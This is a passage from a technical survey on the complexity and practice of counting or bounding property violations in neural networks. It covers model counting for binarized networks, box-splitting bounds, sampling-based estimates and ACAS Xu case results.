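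A shortcut is unlikely, because counting the solutions of an OR of ANDs is also #P-complete. The negation of an AND of ORs with n variables is an OR of ANDs of the same size, and each of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfies exactly one of the two formulas. Subtracting the negation's count from 2ⁿ therefore gives the original formula's count, and Valiant proved that computing this count is #P-complete. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives another example: formulas without negations are always satisfied by setting every variable to 1, yet counting their solutions is still intractable.

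### The same gap in neural networks

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, trace the claim to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues and the full proof to Sälzer and Lange in 2021. The proof shows that the problem is in NP by using a list of which neurons are active as the evidence. The hard part is finding the right list. Given a list, linear programming can find a violating input that matches it or rule one out in polynomial time, just as it does at the end of a constraint solver's branch.

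To show that the problem is as hard as SAT, the proof turns any formula into a network. Marzari and colleagues describe the parts, assuming that each input is 0 or 1 and stands for one variable:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms. This is 0 if every term is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- The AND of n clauses becomes the sum of their values, which reaches n only if every clause is true.

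If the property requires the output to stay below n, the number of clauses, the inputs that violate it are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. For the formula (p OR NOT q) AND (q OR NOT p), the first clause becomes 1 − ReLU(q − p) and the second 1 − ReLU(p − q). The network's output is their sum, 2 − |p − q|, which reaches 2 only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so these two inputs violate the property and satisfy the formula.

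Marzari and colleagues observed that this translation preserves the number of solutions, which a translation meant only to settle the yes-or-no question need not do. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly, so counting violations is #P-complete.

The translation needs one more part if the inputs can lie between 0 and 1. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the example network outputs 2 at all 101 points where p = q, although the formula still has only two solutions. Fractional inputs can even change the yes-or-no answer. Adding the clauses (p OR q) and (NOT p OR NOT q) leaves the formula with no solution, but p = q = 0.5 gives all four clauses the value 1. Marzari and colleagues write that a finer grid can replace their assumption of 0s and 1s, but their three parts alone do not allow this. Alsmann and colleagues describe the missing part,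 which outputs 0 for each input only if that input is exactly 0 or 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this by computing ½ − |x − ½|.

Baluta and colleagues prove a similar result for binarized networks, using single neurons to compute the ORs and the AND. As written, their construction gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, so the unsatisfiable formula p AND NOT p would have a solution. Using one input per variable fixes this.

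Storing a network's numbers in a few bits does not make verification easier in theory. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the decision problem remains NP-complete for these quantised networks. The formula translation uses only 0, 1 and ½ as parameters, which any reasonable number format can represent. An earlier result by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues had suggested that quantised networks might be harder to verify than real-valued ones. Alsmann and colleagues find that the extra difficulty appears only when the property refers to individual bits and the problem also states the number of bits separately from the network. (Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes a few characters but describes enormous numbers.) For a network already stored at a given precision, the problem is no harder than NP, whether or not the property refers to individual bits.

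### How hard is an approximate count?

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it is given the answer to a single exact counting problem. The hierarchy starts with NP and adds problems that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as whether there is a setting of a binarized network's weights for which the property holds on every input. A solver that finds counterexamples can test one setting at a time, but the number of settings doubles with each added weight. If finding solutions were enough to solve such problems quickly, the hierarchy would collapse into its lower levels, which most researchers doubt.

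Approximate counting is much easier than exact counting. Larry Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s that a randomised algorithm can estimate a count with a relative-error guarantee in polynomial time if it can call a perfect solver for NP problems. His method used hash functions to divide the solutions randomly into groups. According to Baluta and colleagues, it required too much computation at the time, and practical tools based on it did not appear until the 2000s, after SAT solvers had improved.

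Without such a solver, even estimating the count within a guaranteed relative error is hard, because the estimate would also show whether any violation exists. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no fast randomised method can provide this guarantee for all binarized networks unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with only occasional false "no" answers. Most researchers think the two classes differ. This obstacle doesn't apply to an OR of ANDs, where finding a solution is trivial. Fast randomised methods can estimate the number of solutions to such a formula within a guaranteed relative error, even though counting them exactly is #P-complete.

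An additive-error guarantee avoids the obstacle in a different way, because it does not require distinguishing a few violations from none. Testing random inputs can provide this guarantee, and the number of tests depends on the chosen error and confidence, not on the size of the network or the region.

### From neurons to a formula

NPAQ follows Stockmeyer's route, with a SAT solver in place of the perfect one. It first has to write the network as a formula. Baluta and colleagues show how with a neuron that has three inputs, each −1 or 1. The neuron adds the inputs, subtracts 2 and applies batch normalisation, a rescaling whose constants do not change after training. It outputs 1 if

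0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

Rearranging this gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Replacing each −1 with a 0 turns the inputs into bits b₁, b₂ and b₃, with x = 2b − 1, and the condition becomes b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so we can round the threshold up to 2 without changing the neuron's output. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its three inputs are 1.

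Every neuron in a binarized network reduces to a condition of the form "at least k of these bits are 1". If a weight is −1, the condition counts the negated bit. The final layer becomes a set of comparisons between the scores for each pair of classes. Many properties can also be written this way. For instance, "at most two flipped pixels" limits how many bits may differ from the original image.

SAT solvers take clauses as input, and writing "at least k of n" directly as clauses can require an enormous number of them. For "at least 50 of 100", every group of 51 bits needs a clause requiring at least one 1, which makes about 10²⁹ clauses. NPAQ instead encodes a circuit that sorts the bits, with the 1s first, so the k-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when at least k of the bits are 1. The circuit needs extra variables for its intermediate results, but its size grows only a little faster than n. The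 formula for a whole network grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### Why extra variables can spoil the count

The extra variables don't affect whether a solution exists, but they can inflate a count of solutions. The trojaned network f2 from the three-bit example is the simplest case. The attacker removed the second input from the neuron above, which left the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. The sorting circuit for two bits is a single part called a comparator. Its first output, y₁, stands for "at least one input is 1", and its second, y₂, for "both inputs are 1".

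To save clauses, the formula encodes only one direction of each output's definition. If y₂ is 1, both inputs must be 1, and if y₁ is 1, at least one input must be 1. However, the formula doesn't require y₁ to be 1 when an input is 1. The neuron's condition requires y₂ = 1, so both inputs must be 1, but y₁ can be either 0 or 1. The formula therefore has two solutions, although only one pair of inputs satisfies the condition.

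Dividing the total by 2 would correct this case but not others. Suppose the condition were "at least one of x₁ and x₃", which requires y₁ = 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each have one solution, because y₂ must be 0. The input (1, 1) would have two, because y₂ could take either value. The formula would have four solutions for three valid inputs, and no single divisor would be right for every input. The formulas that NPAQ handles have up to about 3.5 million variables, so the error could be enormous.

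The remedy is to count the different settings of the original variables and ignore the rest, which computer scientists call projected model counting. In the first case, the two solutions both have x₁ = x₃ = 1, so they count as one. In the second case, the projected count is three. Baluta and colleagues prove that this works whenever the encoded formula meets two conditions, which together they call equi-witnessability (Baluta's later thesis uses the name equicardinality):

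- Every solution of the original formula extends to at least one solution of the encoded one.
- Every solution of the encoded formula, once the extra variables are dropped, is a solution of the original.

The first condition ensures that the projected count misses no solutions, and the second ensures that it includes no false ones. Ordinary encodings for SAT solvers guarantee only that either both formulas have a solution or neither does.

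Baluta and colleagues also prove that when formulas with this property are joined with AND, the result also has the property, as long as the formulas do not share extra variables. NPAQ can therefore encode each neuron separately and join the encodings. It can also place two networks in one formula, for example to count the inputs on which they disagree. NPAQ has to count only over the input bits, because the input determines the outputs of all the hidden neurons.

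### Halving the solutions at random

A region of 2⁹⁶ inputs may have far too many solutions for a solver to list. ApproxMC, the counter inside NPAQ, reduces their number by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint covers about half of the input bits, selected at random, and requires the number of 1s among them to have a randomly chosen parity, even or odd. Each added constraint roughly halves the number of remaining solutions.

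Once few enough solutions remain, the SAT solver lists them. It finds a solution, adds a clause that excludes it and searches again, until it proves that no others exist. If 60 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 60 × 2²⁰, or about 63 million. The counter has to search for the right number of constraints, but the number of solver calls this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

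This would be unreliable with only a few solutions. For example, the network f2 breaks its property on two inputs, 001 and 011. A parity constraint on the second bit keeps one of them, which gives the correct estimate of 1 × 2 = 2. A parity constraint on the first and third bits keeps both or neither, because the two inputs agree on those bits, so the estimate is 4 or 0. Practical counters avoid this by listing the solutions directly when there are only a few.

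For larger sets the errors largely cancel. Any one solution meets a random parity constraint with probability one half, and the results for any two different solutions are independent. This limits how far the number of remaining solutions tends to stray from its average. If the average is 60, the standard deviation is at most √60, or about 8. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the number is off by more than a factor of 1.8 is then at most 8.4%. Repeating the process with new constraints and taking the median makes a bad estimate even less likely.

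None of this depends on where the solutions lie or how rare they are. In their tests, Baluta and colleagues found that the share of inputs satisfying a formula had no significant effect on solving time. Random testing, by contrast, needs more runs as violations become rarer.

The difficulty moves to the solver. For an image of 100 pixels, a typical parity constraint covers about 50 of them, and writing it directly as clauses would take 2⁴⁹ clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses a solver that treats parity constraints as simultaneous equations and simplifies them by elimination.

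Counts with better guarantees take much longer. With NPAQ's default settings, three of the counts on income predictions took between 16 and 20 minutes each. With the tolerance tightened to a factor of 1.1, they took between 3 and 9 hours, because a smaller relative error requires many more solutions in the final list. When the confidence was also raised to 99%, two of the counts took about 15 hours and the third did not finish in 24 hours.

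### Scale and speed

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, though Baluta's thesis gives slightly different figures, with a maximum of 53,010. Yes-or-no verifiers can prove some properties of networks thousands of times larger. NPAQ took at most a minute to encode a network, so it spent nearly all its time counting. It solved 93.2% of the 1,056 formulas within 12 hours and only another 3.9% in the next 12, so more time would probably not have helped much.

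The size of the input region made little difference. NPAQ ran out of time on 2.7% of the robustness problems, whose regions contain at most about 75 million images, and on 5.2% of the trojan and fairness problems, whose input spaces are at least about a trillion times larger. Network depth mattered more, since 27 of the 31 timeouts involved the design with three hidden layers.

Yang and colleagues sped up the process by no longer translating neurons into clauses. Their solver keeps each "at least k of these bits" condition whole and keeps running counts of the bits set to 1 and the bits not yet set. It needs no sorting circuit or extra variables. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 only when at least two of its three bits are 1. If its output must be 1 and one bit is already 0, the solver can immediately infer from the counts that the other two bits must be 1.

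They tested several counters on the 960 robustness problems from the NPAQ study, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

| Counter | Type of count | How it represents neurons | Problems counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak | Exact | Clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | Approximate | Clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Approximate | Linear inequalities over bits | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN (Yang and colleagues) | Approximate | Whole neurons | 868 |

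In the first two rows, approximate counting solved far more problems than exact counting from the same kind of formula, which fits the theory. Finding a single counterexample was easier still. The solver inside ApproxMC-BNN determined whether one existed in all 960 problems, taking about one second on average and at most 75 seconds. Counting finished on only 868 of them, in roughly three minutes on average.

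These problems may not show how large the difference is in general. Violations are common in most of them, so a solver can often find one almost immediately. Yang and colleagues also did not include the problems from the trojan and fairness studies, where the regions are too large to check input by input and hashing is most useful.

### Certified counts

A count of 63 million cannot be checked by running the network once, as a counterexample can. The solver could have missed some of the remaining solutions, and each one it missed would lower the estimate by about a million.

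Yang and colleagues built a counter that also produces a certificate. The certificate records how many parity constraints the counter added and which solutions remained, and checking it requires a proof that there were no others. A separate program checks each step, and they used mathematical software to prove that this checker is correct. They also had a computer-checked proof that the algorithm provides its stated relative-error guarantee. The stated confidence depends on the random choices being truly random, which the certificate does not establish.

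With certificates, the new counter finished 832 of the 960 problems within 5,000 seconds, 36 fewer than without them. The checker confirmed 827 of these counts, or 86% of all the problems. The best earlier certified method, which used clauses, finished 663 counts, but its checker confirmed only 41 (4%). The earlier certificates were huge because they had to give a value for every extra variable in every solution. On problems that both methods certified, the new one was 218 times faster on average.

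The checks also uncovered a bug in the researchers' own solver. If a neuron's output is 0, fewer than k of its n bits are 1, or equivalently, at least n − k + 1 of the negated bits are 1. The solver switched to this second form but did not update which values it was watching for, so it sometimes drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues say ordinary testing would not easily have found the mistake. Certification is particularly valuable for counting because a wrong count looks as plausible as a right one.

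### Decision diagrams

Some exact counters convert the formula into a form that makes counting easy, such as a binary decision diagram. This is a graph that tests one bit at a time and ends at "true" or "false". Paths merge when they leave the same condition to check on the remaining bits. For the formula "at least two of three bits are 1", the diagram starts with the first bit. If it is 1, at least one of the other two must also be 1, which is true for three of their four settings. If it is 0, both of the others must be 1, which is true for one of the four. The formula therefore has four solutions out of eight possible settings.

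Counting this way takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, regardless of the number of solutions. The diagram also makes it easy to weight the inputs. If the first bit is 1 with probability 90%, the branch for 1 gets nine times the weight of the branch for 0. An engineer can reuse the same diagram to count with different weights, with little extra computation.

The difficult step is building the decision diagram. A single neuron has a small diagram, because only the number of 1s so far matters. A diagram for many neurons may have to track many such totals at once, and its size can then grow exponentially. BDD4BNN, a tool that Yedi Zhang and colleagues presented in 2021, uses decision diagrams to analyse binarized networks.

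All of these tools work on binarized networks. Converting an ordinary network into a binarized one would not let them count the original network's violations, because the conversion generally does not preserve them, as Marzari and colleagues note. Even an exact, certified count for the binarized version therefore provides little information about how often the original network fails.

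## How can the violation rate be bounded by dividing up the input region?

Model counters need a logical formula, and an ordinary network with 32-bit weights is usually far too large to write as one. Tools for these networks instead divide the input region into boxes, each with a lower and upper limit on every input, and look for boxes where all inputs satisfy the property or all of them violate it. A box that contains only violations adds its whole probability to the violation rate, and a box without violations adds nothing.

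### Exact counting

Marzari and colleagues count violations on a grid by running a yes-or-no verifier up to twice on each box. The first run looks for an input that breaks the property. If there is none, the box adds 0 to the count. Otherwise, a second run looks for an input that satisfies the property, and if there is none, every point in the box is a violation. If the box contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half.

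The 8,951 violations among the 10,201 grid points of their small two-input network fit a run with only three cuts, which would leave four boxes:

| First input | Second input | Grid points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 51 × 101 = 5,151 | all violations |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 1 | 50 × 51 = 2,550 | all violations |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | all violations |
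| 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | no violations |

Such a run would take 13 calls to the verifier, compared with one call to find a single counterexample. The algorithm works with any sound and complete verifier. An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to rule out violations that do not exist, so the count can be too high.

The boundary between safe and violating inputs rarely follows the edges of boxes. If it runs diagonally, the algorithm has to keep splitting the boxes along it, in the worst case until each box contains a single grid point. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Even the two-input times are hard to justify, because a grid with steps of 0.001 has only about a million points, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in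 about a second.

### Bounds that tighten over time

Boetius and colleagues do not wait until every box is settled. Their tool PV, like FairSquare, keeps two running totals of probability: V for the boxes that it has proved to contain only violations, and S for the boxes that it has proved safe. Then

V ≤ violation rate ≤ 1 − S

The gap between the two bounds is the probability of the boxes that are still unsettled.

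As an example, take two inputs, x and y, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a property that fails wherever x + y exceeds 1.4. The violations form a triangle in one corner of the unit square with two sides of length 0.6, so the true rate is 0.6²/2 = 18%. To settle a smaller square, it is enough to check two of its corners, because x + y is lowest at the bottom left and highest at the top right. Cutting the unit square into quarters gives one safe square, where x + y is at most 1, and three that contain both kinds of input. Cutting every square into quarters again in each round gives these bounds:

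| Squares | Only violations | Safe | Unsettled | Bounds on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% to 75% |
| 16 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.25% to 37.5% |
| 64 | 6 | 49 | 9 | 9.4% to 23.4% |
| 256 | 36 | 201 | 19 | 14.1% to 21.5% |

The bounds never get wider, so a user who only needs to know that the rate is below 25% can stop after the third round.

A network's output may peak anywhere in a box, not only at the corners, so PV uses bound propagation to compute limits on the output over each whole box, handling many boxes at once. A box can remain unsettled because it contains both inputs that violate the property and inputs that satisfy it, or because the limits are too wide. Splitting the box helps in both cases. PV splits the boxes with the highest probability first, since settling those narrows the bounds on the violation rate most. To choose which input variable to split, it uses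 interval arithmetic to quickly estimate how close each possible split would bring one of the halves to being settled.

Choosing cuts by the estimate has no proof of completeness, because it could in principle run forever without cutting along a particular input. Always cutting the longest side of the box is provably complete, but when Boetius and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 small fairness problems, it solved only 8, while the estimate solved all 18. Using the estimate but cutting the longest side every tenth time is also provably complete, and it solved all 18 only slightly more slowly than the estimate alone.

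PV can use any input distribution for which it can calculate the probability of a box. When the inputs are independent, this is the product of each input's probability of falling within its range in the box. For correlated, normally distributed inputs, PV starts with independent normal inputs and adds a layer in front of the network that mixes them to create the correlations. If an input has no upper limit, PV splits its range at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the probability in the last, unlimited box shrinks towards zero.

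### CountingProVe

The 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues also describes a faster method, CountingProVe, which gives up certainty. Instead of examining all the boxes, it follows one random path down to a small box and scales up the count it finds there. One run has three steps:

1. Sample inputs from the current box and find the median of the violations along one input. Cut the box there, so that about half of the known violations lie on each side.
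2. Choose one side at random, with equal chances, and discard the other. Repeat both steps until the box is small enough for an exact count.
3. If the box contains c violations after s cuts and the whole region has N grid points, estimate the violation rate as r = 2^(s−β) × c/N.

The number β is a safety margin that lowers the estimate. To see what it achieves, consider any one violation. Wherever the cut falls, the violation has a one-half chance of being on the side that the algorithm keeps, so it survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s). If the region has K violations, the average value of c is therefore K/2^s, and the average value of r is

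2^(−β) × K/N = 2^(−β) × v

where v is the true rate. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Here v is 2^β times the average of r, so one run overestimates the rate with probability at most 2^(−β).

CountingProVe makes t independent runs and reports the smallest estimate. This is too high only if all t estimates are, which has probability at most

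(2^(−β))^t = 2^(−βt)

Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350. With this β, a single run guarantees almost nothing, because its lower bound can be too high with probability up to 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%. For 350 runs, that limit falls to 2^(−7), or 1 in 128, so the reported lower bound is correct with at least 99.2% confidence.

For an upper bound, they apply the same method to the safe inputs and subtract the result from 1. This bound also has 99.2% confidence. The interval as a whole is guaranteed only 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99.2% they state, because it is wrong if either bound is wrong, and the two failure probabilities can add up to 1 in 64. Making 400 runs for each bound instead of 350 would raise the interval's guarantee to 99.2%.

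The proof holds even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly, but balanced cuts give better bounds. If a run ends in a box without violations, its estimate is 0, and so is the reported lower bound. With perfectly balanced cuts, every run would return exactly 2^(−β) times the true rate. The published results come close to this. For a two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, five runs with β = 1.5 gave an interval of 19.39% to 84.35% in 32 seconds. Perfectly balanced cuts would have given a lower bound of 2^(−1.5) × 55.22% ≈ 19.5%, so nearly all of the error in the lower bound comes from β. With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, the interval narrowed to 54.13% to 57.5%, but the computation took 34 minutes.

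A small β is still a problem when violations are rare, because it lowers the estimate of the safe share and so raises the upper bound on the violation rate. Even if a network had no violations and every cut were perfect, β = 0.02 would give an estimated safe share of 98.6% and an upper bound of 1.4%. On five ACAS Xu networks that fully satisfy another property, φ3, CountingProVe's upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%. Reducing the 1.4% bound to 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 4,900 runs.

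### Violation rates for ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues used CountingProVe to bound the violation rate of φ2 on 34 ACAS Xu networks, taking about four hours per network. For network 2.7, the bounds are 2.35% and 5.22%. They say that a yes-or-no verifier returns one violation for this network, while their lower bound implies at least 23,547 when inputs are rounded to three decimals. That figure is 2.35% of 1,001², the number of points on a grid with two inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and with 1,001 values for each, the lower bound would be about 24 trillion violations.

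The intervals can't be used to rank the networks, although Marzari and colleagues list choosing the safest model first among the uses for counting. All 34 intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so all 34 networks could have the same violation rate.

The method also compares badly with simple sampling. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) estimated the safe share of the input region for most of these networks, using a million random inputs and about half a second per network. For network 2.7, the estimate implies a violation rate of 2.65%, with a standard error of under 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe's interval is 2.87 points wide and is also only probably correct, so its four hours of computation seem to bring no benefit. The sampling estimates fall inside CountingProVe's interval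 for all 33 networks that both papers cover, which supports its correctness.

PV's bounds are better evidence than CountingProVe's because they do not depend on chance. The table compares the two sets of bounds on three networks. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a later counter by Marzari and two colleagues that runs on a graphics processor.

| Network | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | PV, 1 minute | PV, 10 minutes | PV, 1 hour | Exact rate (time) |
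|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.10–2.61% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.03–0.51% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 4.3 | 1.30–3.61% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.96–1.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 5.8 | 1.96–4.65% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.90–2.66% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

After ten minutes, the intervals for networks 4.3 and 5.8 still overlap slightly. After an hour, none of the three overlap, which proves that, with all inputs weighted equally, 4.9 has the lowest violation rate and 5.8 the highest. Only one minute per network was enough to prove that network 5.7, with a rate of at least 1.99%, has a higher violation rate than ten of the other 35 networks that Boetius and colleagues tested.

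PV does not always do this well. It also ran for an hour on two other ACAS Xu properties, φ7 and φ8, each on one network. It bounded the violation rate between 0% and 30.45% for φ7 and between 0% and 15.23% for φ8, so the bounds don't establish whether either property is violated at all.

The method was faster on smaller regions. Boetius and colleagues took 25 random inputs to network 1.1 and let the distance and angle to the intruder vary by up to 5% of their full range in either direction. They then bounded how often the network would issue each of the five advisories, to within 0.1 percentage points. This took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes in a similar experiment with an older tool, SpaceScanner, on better hardware. For one of the 25 inputs, the network issued "weak right", but it issued that advisory for only about 3.5% of the surrounding region. It issued "clear of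 conflict" for 62%, "strong right" for 19% and "strong left" for 16%.

### Where the violations lie

The boxes used to bound a violation rate can also identify which inputs fail, which the rate alone does not. The set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is called a preimage. The boxes that a tool has proved safe approximate the preimage of the safe outputs from inside, and the boxes that contain only violations approximate the preimage of the unsafe outputs. Marzari and colleagues compute the first approximation in their paper on safe regions, using the tool ε-ProVe.

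ε-ProVe replaces bound propagation with sampling. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them are safe, it records the box as safe, and if all of them are violations, it records the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box and tests both parts, until the boxes reach a minimum size. Any box still unsettled at that point does not count as safe.

A box that passes this test can still contain violations, but it is very unlikely to contain many. If more than 0.5% of the box were violations, 3,500 random inputs would miss them all with probability at most 0.995^3500, or about 1 in 41 million. With up to about 41,000 boxes, the chance that any of them exceeds the 0.5% limit is therefore below 0.1%, which gives the tool its 99.9% confidence. Marzari and colleagues checked this on a network with two inputs by running an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had recorded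 as safe. Only two contained any violations, at rates of 0.049% or less.

On the ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, the method took between 4 and 28 seconds and returned between 601 and 2,875 safe boxes. For network 2.7, the boxes cover 95.69% of the region, while an estimate from a million random inputs puts the safe share at 97.35%. The results depend heavily on how the cuts are chosen. On network 2.1, the best rule, which looks for the cut that best separates safe samples from violations, gave 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds. Cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of its safe samples gave 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes.

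Subtracting the safe share from 1 gives an upper bound on the violation rate only if the 0.5% allowance is added back. For network 2.7, this raises the figure from 4.31% to 4.79%. Omitting the allowance matters more when violations are rare. Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on 36 networks and list an upper bound of 0.00% for networks 3.2, 3.3, 4.2 and 5.3, each after about a second. The verifier α,β-CROWN has proved that 3.3 and 4.2 satisfy φ2. (Marzari and colleagues report both proofs in their counting paper, yet include 3.3 among the networks that violate the property.) But if the 2026 competition results are ordered by property, only two of these 36 networks satisfy φ2, so 3.2 and 5.3 must have violations that ε-ProVe's samples missed. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the rate to 0.5%, but a reader would take 0.00% to mean that the networks are safe.

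An engineer can use the boxes to choose inputs for retraining. Marzari and colleagues also suggest shielding, which blocks unsafe actions while the system is in use. For example, a backup controller could take over whenever the input lies outside the safe boxes. Proved boxes are a better basis for a shield than sampled ones, because an attacker or an unusual situation could lead the system to the few violations that sampling missed. PV proves its boxes but needs only their total probability, so it can discard them. Storing them would take more memory, but it would show the engineer which inputs are certainly safe, which certainly fail, and which lie in the unsettled strip between them.

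### The cost of more inputs

In the unit square, the number of unsettled squares grew from 3 to 5, 9 and 19. It roughly doubles each round because only squares on the boundary remain unsettled. Each new square has a quarter of the area of a square from the previous round, so the gap between the bounds roughly halves.

The same improvement takes more boxes when the network has more inputs. Halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2^d smaller boxes, and a boundary that passes through the original box typically still passes through about 2^(d−1) of them. Narrowing the gap by a factor of 10 therefore takes about 10^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 10 times as many for two inputs and 10,000 times as many for five. For a digit image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

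PV's results on ACAS Xu roughly follow this pattern. With five inputs, 60 times as much work should narrow the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap narrowed by a factor of 2.7 for network 4.3 and 2.6 for network 5.8. It narrowed by a factor of 7.4 for network 4.9, perhaps because most of its unsettled boxes after one minute were not on the boundary and only needed tighter limits on the output to be settled.

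The estimate is too pessimistic when some inputs hardly affect the result, since a tool that chooses its cuts well can avoid cutting along those inputs. In the census experiment by Boetius and colleagues, going from four attributes to seven multiplied the number of possible people by about 800, but PV's running time grew only sixfold, from 219 to 1,314 seconds.

Sampling inside boxes does not remove the problem either. ε-ProVe's second guarantee is that if the safe region can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least k times the minimum size, the tool probably finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. The 2 is there because ε-ProVe's cuts may not line up with the true edges, so each side can lose up to one minimum size at each end. For k = 10, the guaranteed share is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and less than 1% with 22. Actual results can be much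 better. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took a minute to find safe boxes covering 64.72% of the input region, about 96% of the safe share estimated by random sampling.

### Splitting on neurons

Like many yes-or-no verifiers, Wang and Tsiotras's tool, BaB-prob, divides the problem by whether neurons are active or inactive, rather than into boxes. This can help, as the unit square shows. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + y − 1.4) and the property requires an output of 0. Splitting on the one neuron separates the inputs where it is inactive, which are all safe, from those where it is active, which are violations except on the boundary. The active part is the triangle that covers 18% of the square. One split therefore gives the exact violation rate, while 256 squares left a gap of more than 7 percentage points.

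In a network with several layers, the boundary where a later neuron changes state is bent because it depends on the states of earlier neurons. BaB-prob therefore encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions of the input. In each condition that defines a branch, replacing the neuron's value with one of these functions makes the condition stricter, and replacing it with the other makes it looser. The stricter conditions give a lower bound on the branch's probability, and the looser ones give an upper bound. The tool adds up these bounds over all branches, then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. To choose which neuron to split on, it estimates how loose the bounds would remain after each possible split.

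The probability of a branch can be hard to calculate because a branch is the set of inputs that meet a list of linear conditions, and such a set can have many slanted sides. Boetius and colleagues consider splitting on neurons promising but point out that integrating over these shapes takes a lot of computation, whereas the probability of a box is usually a simple product. Wang and Tsiotras note that the calculation is easy for normally distributed inputs. This is true for one condition, but the standard methods for many conditions at once are numerical and often rely on random sampling. For other distributions, Wang and Tsiotras suggest integration or sampling. If BaB-prob uses sampling for this step, its bounds are no longer certain, and it loses the main advantage that PV has over ε-ProVe.

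Wang and Tsiotras tested BaB-prob on untrained networks, on classifiers for digits and small colour photographs, and on problems from the 2025 verification competition. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier tools on networks with a medium or large number of inputs. The computation it requires depends less on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons whose state is uncertain, each of which can double the number of branches.

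## When is it enough to test random inputs?

Dividing an input region into boxes takes more work with every added input dimension, and splitting on neurons takes more with every uncertain neuron. Random testing does neither. A tester draws N inputs independently from the input distribution, runs the network on each, and reports X/N as the estimated violation rate, where X is the number of inputs that break the property. The tester needs the network's outputs but not its weights.

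A concentration bound limits how far such an estimate is likely to fall from the true rate v. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest, holds for every value of v:

P(|X/N − v| ≥ η) ≤ 2e^(−2Nη²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the error probability that the tester will accept, gives the number of samples:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

For an additive error η of one percentage point and 99% confidence, N is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500. N does not depend on the size of the network or the region, so the same number of samples is enough for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and for an image classifier with 50 million, although each run of the classifier takes longer.

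Narrowing the margin of error η takes many more samples than raising the confidence 1 − δ. Reducing η from 1 percentage point to 0.1 takes 100 times as many samples, about 2.65 million, while reducing δ from 1% to one in a billion only quadruples the number, to about 107,000. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty to confidence intervals in high-risk uses. This is a fairly weak argument against sampling when failures are common, because with δ at one in a billion, a bug in the verifier is more likely to cause an error than an unlucky sample. The argument is much stronger when failures are rare, because a sample may miss them altogether.

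### When every test passes

If the true violation rate is v, all N tests pass with probability (1 − v)^N. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for v gives the zero-failure rule: after N tests without a failure, the rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln(20), which is 2.996. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If 300 random inputs all pass, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion passes. A test with one failure is still useful, because one failure in N inputs raises the 95% bound only from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

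### The digit networks again

A computer could have run the small digit networks on every image in the regions NPAQ used for its robustness counts, so those counts did not require a model counter.

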